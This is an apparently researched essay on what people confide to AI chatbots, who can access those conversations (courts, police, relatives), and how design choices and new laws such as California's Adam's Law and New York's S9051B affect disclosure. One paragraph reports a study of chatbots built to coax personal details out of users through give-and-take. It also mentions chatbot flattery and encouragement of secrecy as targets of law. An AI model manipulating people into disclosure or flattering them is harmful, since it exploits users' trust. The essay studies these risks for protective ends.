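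OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but the judge found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This doesn't settle the question for other users. If later courts decide that the Act doesn't apply, conversations with ChatGPT will lack a protection that emails have. The case is also very unusual, because the media had already published many of the conversations and nobody in British Columbia had asked the court to protect them.

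Police can ask OpenAI for data directly. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires American police to get a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses conversations, except in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. It normally tells the user first unless the law forbids it. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports, and those for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

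| Government requests received | For conversations and other content | For other user data | In emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests for content rose more than tenfold between the first period and the last but remain very rare. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to these requests. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that is roughly one in ten million. The figures exclude searches of people's phones, civil lawsuits and users OpenAI reported on its own initiative.

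In a civil case, the other side can subpoena OpenAI for a user's conversations through a California court. But OpenAI (2026) says it may object if the other side hasn't first tried to get them from the user. A divorce lawyer would therefore usually ask the client's spouse for the conversations first.

### Conversations that users made public

Some conversations have become public because people pressed a share button. In June 2025, people using Meta's AI app posted questions about medical and legal problems to its public feed, and some apparently didn't realise that strangers could read them. At the time, ChatGPT let users make a shared conversation visible to search engines. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations in Google's results that July, and OpenAI withdrew the option. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot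 Grok, whose share button created a public web page.

A link to a shared chatbot conversation leads to a web page that anyone who has the address can usually open. Someone who sends the link to a sister may not realize that other people could read the conversation too.

### What users know, and whether it changes what they say

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* polled 1,944 American adults through an online panel in June 2026. Only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena AI conversations, and 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. 58% were uncomfortable with that training. DuckDuckGo runs Duck.ai, a chat service that it promotes as more private, so it benefits if people distrust its rivals.

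In the same survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 43% among parents and 25% among users with no children at home. This is a loose definition of a secret, since a woman who told a chatbot and her husband about a miscarriage, but not her colleagues, could count.

People seem to hold some things back. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which 277 chatbot users said how often they shared ten kinds of personal data. They reported often sharing information about work and education, but rarely passwords, criminal records, religion or political views. But people may not remember what they let slip in a long conversation. Earlier studies reviewed in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that empathetic replies can increase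 disclosure even among users who otherwise guard their privacy.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, participants who knew a lot about how companies handle data weren't consistently more worried or more protective of their own data. Several did choose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time, and others used temporary chats or a service that needed no account.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots that researchers designed to extract personal details. The most effective ones engaged users in give-and-take and made them less aware of the risk. The researchers found a significant gap between people's awareness of privacy risks and what they disclosed.

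None of these studies tested whether people disclose less after learning who else can read their conversations. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants, before they confide in a chatbot, that the company stores conversations, that staff may read some of them and that a court can demand them. They could compare what the two halves disclosed that day and a month later, when the warning's effect might have worn off. In Gratch and colleagues' experiment with a virtual interviewer, people were more guarded when they believed that a person was watching. A warning about human reviewers might have a similar effect, but a slight chance that a stranger will read something later is much less intimidating than someone listening now.

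### A stranger at a company or a relative at home

Many users can reasonably worry more about their family seeing their chats than about OpenAI seeing them. A contractor who read the man's story would not know him and would have little reason to act on it, whereas his partner might leave him. In Shi and colleagues' studies, people who preferred AI to a stranger also expected it to be better at keeping a confidence.

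The mothers Sharmin and Afrin surveyed seem to have reasoned similarly. Those in their home country were more likely than those abroad to avoid Facebook parenting groups and prefer a language model, perhaps because more of their relatives and neighbours were in those groups. The sample was small, but a mother whose in-laws criticise how she feeds her baby has good reason to fear them more than a technology company.

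The argument is weaker when the people someone is hiding from can get hold of the company's record. A partner can pick up an unlocked phone, an employer can open a work account, and a lawyer can demand the conversations in a custody dispute years later. A decision to confide in a chatbot that was reasonable at the time may look worse by then. Most people who confide in one probably haven't considered this, if only a quarter know that their conversations can be subpoenaed.

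The risk is greatest for people who expect a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, and for people who live with someone who checks their devices. These two groups need different precautions. A Temporary Chat would keep the man's confession out of the history that his partner might scroll through, but a court could still order OpenAI to hand it over while the company held a copy.

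## Which changes in design and law could reduce harm without discouraging disclosure?

A safeguard can stop people from disclosing the problem it is meant to catch. Suppose 100 people would tell a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide, and its reply leads 20 to get help. If the company also alerts a relative, 30% of those who disclose get help. But users know about the alerts, so some keep quiet. If 20 keep quiet, 24 of the other 80 get help, and the alerts are still worthwhile. If 40 keep quiet, only 18 get help, which is worse than having no alerts.

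These numbers are invented, and real ones don't seem to exist. Researchers have tested some design changes in short experiments but have hardly studied how alerts or laws affect what people are willing to say.

### Human features

Companies often give chatbots human features to make people more willing to use them, as Klein (2025) notes in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of text chatbots. But experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these features help people talk about something shameful.

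*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In the experiment that Schlögl summarised, by contrast, people disclosed more to a chatbot with a small stylised photo of a woman than to one with a drawing of a robot or a plain circle, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The results may differ because a face that moves and speaks might seem to watch the user, while a still photo doesn't, but no one appears to have tested this.

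Developers could remove the features most likely to cause attachment, such as claims to have feelings, and keep the polite and considerate wording. Someone ashamed of a debt doesn't need a chatbot to say it missed him in order to confide in it. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models made people sadder when the conversations ended.

### A chatbot that forgets

People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether a chatbot could have the same effect. On each of two consecutive days, 127 Americans talked to a chatbot for about four minutes, once about hobbies and once about loneliness, in random order.

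For half of the participants, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation, which would help it "remain judgement free". For the rest, it was a "friendly companion" that would remember what they said and get to know them. The questions were the same for both groups. The table shows average ratings of the conversation about loneliness, from 1 to 7.

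| Chatbot | Comfort, loneliness on day one | Comfort, loneliness on day two | Wish to continue, loneliness on day one | Wish to continue, loneliness on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.92 | 6.04 | 4.73 | 4.27 |
| Companion | 5.20 | 5.87 | 4.66 | 5.24 |

People felt more comfortable with the stranger only when loneliness came up on the first day. When they had talked about books and cooking the day before, comfort hardly differed between the two, and people with the companion were more eager to continue.

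The two groups did not differ significantly in how honest people said they had been or in how much they wrote. Answers were longer on average with the stranger (84 words compared with 71), but that could be chance. Honesty ratings were close to the top of the scale in both groups, so they had little room to rise. The experiment therefore shows that presenting a chatbot as temporary can make people more comfortable at first, but it does not show that they tell it more.

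Each combination of chatbot and order had only about 32 people, and the researchers made many comparisons, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance. The stranger chatbot also said it would not judge and hid the previous day's conversation, while the companion chatbot displayed it. Either difference could have mattered more than memory.

Still, the pattern makes sense, because a chatbot that announces it will remember everything and then immediately asks about broken relationships is rather intrusive. One person who used the companion was reluctant to go into detail about relationships and "kept some responses vague". In earlier experiments that Cox and colleagues review, people felt more engaged but also more worried about privacy when chatbots referred to past conversations. A sensible default might be to forget a first confession unless the user asks the chatbot to keep it.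 The man with the credit cards might want no record on the first night, then want the chatbot to remember his repayment plan a week later.

A chatbot's promise to forget can also mislead people. The researchers recorded everything participants typed, including to the chatbot that said it would not remember, so that they could count words and fix faults, but they did not read the answers. OpenAI can hold a Temporary Chat for up to 30 days. A chatbot that promises to forget should also tell users how long the company keeps a copy.

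### Reminders and breaks

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. These notices are meant to prevent deception, and some laws require companies to repeat them to discourage attachment.

People who fear judgement may even benefit from a notice that they are talking to an AI. Gratch and colleagues, and later Raveendhran and Foulk, found that people feared judgement less when they believed they were dealing with a machine. But knowing this can also make the conversation less intimate. In experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, students felt closer to the AI than to human partners only when they thought the AI was human. The AI label only slightly shortened what students wrote, so a notice might reduce attachment more than it reduces disclosure.

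Participants in those experiments were told only once, at the beginning, so the results don't show what happens when a reminder interrupts a conversation. One companion user described earlier was sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Reminding that person every few hours that the companion isn't human would not give them anyone else to talk to.

Break prompts are meant to limit heavy use. California's *SB 243*, in force since January 2026, requires one at least every three hours for users the company knows are under 18. The average participant in the 28-day ChatGPT trial used it for only a few minutes a day and would never have seen one. This may not matter if the prompts are for a small group of very heavy users. But someone who has spent three hours describing a crisis could take the prompt as a sign that they have said too much. Researchers could test this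 by showing the prompt to only some heavy users, then comparing the two groups' dependence and what they disclose afterwards.

### Encouraging people to tell someone else

Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots should encourage human contact. In similar guidance from November 2025, the American Psychological Association advised people not to rely on chatbots for psychological treatment and urged developers to prevent unhealthy dependence.

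Developers' rules permit emotional support but discourage isolation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution allows Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI added a rule in October 2025 that its models should support people's ties to the wider world, even if someone sees the model as a companion. The models may not always behave as the companies intend.

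The wording of the encouragement probably matters a great deal. If the man admits the debt and the chatbot first replies, "You should talk to your partner," he may feel that it is taking her side or trying to get rid of him. The chatbot could instead respond to what he said, then ask what he is most afraid she will say and offer to help him write an opening sentence. This would still encourage him to tell her, while making it easier to do. No study described here has compared these two approaches. The best measure would be whether people had told anyone a month later.

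### Alerting a person the user has chosen

A chatbot can also contact somebody itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature launched in May. A user over 18 names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree it is serious, the contact receives a short message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

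The alert contains nothing from the conversation. The man could name his brother, who might then learn that he was in danger without finding out about his debt. The man would also know about the alert before it went out. This protects openness much better than an unexpected alert to someone the user would never have chosen.

Staff review should catch many of the false alarms that automatic detectors raise, but it means that a stranger reads the conversation. An hour's wait for review can also be too long in an emergency, so ChatGPT still refers people to helplines and emergency services.

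The feature's biggest weakness is that it does nothing unless someone has set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told the reporter or her editor about it, and didn't tell a colleague who opened a new account. When asked directly about the feature, the voice version first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

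Suicide prevention experts gave NPR mixed opinions of the feature. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a prevention charity, had held focus groups in which people who had experienced suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman of the University of Alabama pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may refuse to name anyone, especially if they have never told anyone how they feel. She still considered the feature another chance to connect them with someone.

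Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally like all users to have the option of naming a contact before any emergency. Asking everyone at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery does, would also avoid singling anybody out. A person who is asked only after mentioning suicide may regret the disclosure.

### Alerting parents and the police

The case for alerting parents is strongest when a child is in immediate danger, because a parent can stay with them that night. But the parent may be the problem. A boy whose father hits him, or a girl afraid to tell her parents she is gay, might say nothing to a chatbot that could report to them. Several of the teenagers Ramirez and colleagues interviewed already had this worry about therapists.

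OpenAI's alerts to parents with linked accounts may not be reliable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they did not work as intended. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product and found that it failed in five key areas. Unreliable alerts could be worse than none, because teenagers who know about them may confide less while parents rely on warnings that don't arrive.

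Anthropic takes a less intrusive approach to suicide risk. In December 2025, it described a banner in Claude's app that directs people to helplines when software detects a risk. Because the banner doesn't alert anyone else, it should discourage fewer people from confiding, but the person at risk still has to contact a helpline.

Companies have more reason to act without consent when the risk is violence against somebody else. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about one referral for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. OpenAI didn't break the figure down, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals prevented harm and how many sent police to somebody harmless.

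The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. This could deny information to someone planning an attack, but it would also end any chance of talking them out of it. A new mother may be frightened by unwanted thoughts of harming her baby that she has no wish to act on. If the chatbot ended the conversation, she might conclude that the thoughts are as monstrous as she feared and never mention them to a doctor.

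### New rules for children's chatbots

SB 243 also requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services, before their companion chatbots can talk to anyone. The law defines these chatbots by what they can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

In September 2026, California passed a second, much more detailed law, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. Only four legislators voted against it, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. New York's governor signed a similar law, S9051B, on 28 October. The table compares the two laws, using the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

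| Rule for users under 18 | California's Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago |
| Emotional support | Companies must try to prevent encouragement to rely on the chatbot | No unprompted questions about the user's feelings |
| Praise | Companies must try to prevent excessive flattery | No flattery or sycophancy |
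| Time | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes it | No limit |
| Secrecy | Companies must try to prevent encouragement to hide use | No encouragement to keep conversations secret |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents | The attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 per child for an intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |
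| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws sensibly target flattery and secrecy, since a chatbot can be easy to talk to without either. California's rule on emotional support is well aimed too, because a chatbot could still comfort a girl who has fallen out with her friends, as long as it doesn't encourage her to depend on it.

New York's rules on memory and emotional questions could prevent a chatbot from detecting that someone is in trouble. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions on Monday that he isn't sleeping, and on Wednesday, while asking for help with algebra, that he has stopped seeing his friends. Under these rules, the chatbot can't use what he said on Monday, and asking how he feels might count as an unprompted emotional question. Peart and colleagues found that most models already respond weakly to scattered signs of distress, and the rules could discourage companies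 from improving those responses.

California avoids part of this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its memory rule. New York's new law has no such exception. The state's first companion law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, remains in place and requires companies to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. That requirement does not cover a teenager who says only that he isn't sleeping.

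If a Californian company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. It can't notify the parent if this could put the child at risk of serious harm. Children with linked accounts must also be told in advance that a parent may hear about such conversations. This warning is honest, but it could stop some of them from confiding. Offering a crisis line lets a company help without telling the family, but if the child then seriously self-harms because of the conversations, the company must try to notify a parent.

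The one-hour limit has no stated exception for a teenager who is describing abuse when the time runs out. A company could keep its crisis support available past the limit, and would be wise to do so.

### Age checks for adults

Rules for children also affect adults, because companies have to find out which users are children. In California, companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Under New York's law, they can't offer the banned features to any user until they have checked that the user is an adult, as Bot Mutiny explains in *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). They can't accept an adult's own word as proof of age.

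A woman who wants to ask a chatbot about an affair may be unwilling to scan her driving licence first to prove her age. In the *Digital Confessions* experiment, people who felt more anonymous also said they had disclosed more intimate things. To protect privacy, New York requires companies to offer at least one age check that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. In California, many apps will receive only an age bracket from the phone's operating system, which reveals much less than an ID. But Eichen and Leong explain that this may not work in a web browser, where draft rules would permit face scans or ID checks.

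The Business Council, a New York business group, opposed the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the broad definitions would effectively ban minors from useful educational and general-purpose tools. Supporters wanted to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with children, the purpose given in Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The text seems to cover general-purpose chatbots, but no court has ruled on this.

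The New York law's starting date is also slightly uncertain. The bill and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, both give 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June. California may have a six-month gap in its rules for minors. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes the older rules, including the three-hour break reminder, but most of the replacements start six months later.

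### Limits on AI therapy

Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals can use AI for administrative work but can't let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. The law should stop companies from selling an untested chatbot as a substitute for treatment. It probably doesn't affect the man's midnight conversation, because ChatGPT isn't sold as therapy.

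That may be the right place to draw the line. If a state also penalised companies whenever a general-purpose chatbot discussed depression, the cheapest way to comply would be to refuse the subject. Some users would see a doctor, but others would go back to telling nobody. California's new law draws a similar line for children by targeting attempts to diagnose or treat them, while allowing chatbots to give suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

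### Protecting what people confide

Legal protection for conversations is one of the few safeguards that could make people more open. Sam Altman has proposed a privilege like the one for therapy, which would make it harder to use someone's words against them in court. It would not stop a partner from reading the conversations on an unlocked phone, and it would do little to make users more open if, like many, they don't know that a court can demand their conversations.

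Deleting conversations sooner would protect people without creating a new legal privilege. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's bill defined an "ephemeral mode" that would permanently delete a conversation from the company's systems within 48 hours. The final law doesn't mention this mode. It requires a company to keep relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent about a threat of self-harm, or knows that a child died or was seriously hurt because of the conversations.

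Families who sue over a death need to show what the chatbot said, and a company that deleted everything after two days would also be deleting the evidence against itself. A strict privilege could cause the same problem if the company could use it to withhold conversations. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the privilege to the user, and after a death to the user's family. Users and families could then use the conversations against the company, while an employer or a former husband would find them much harder to obtain.
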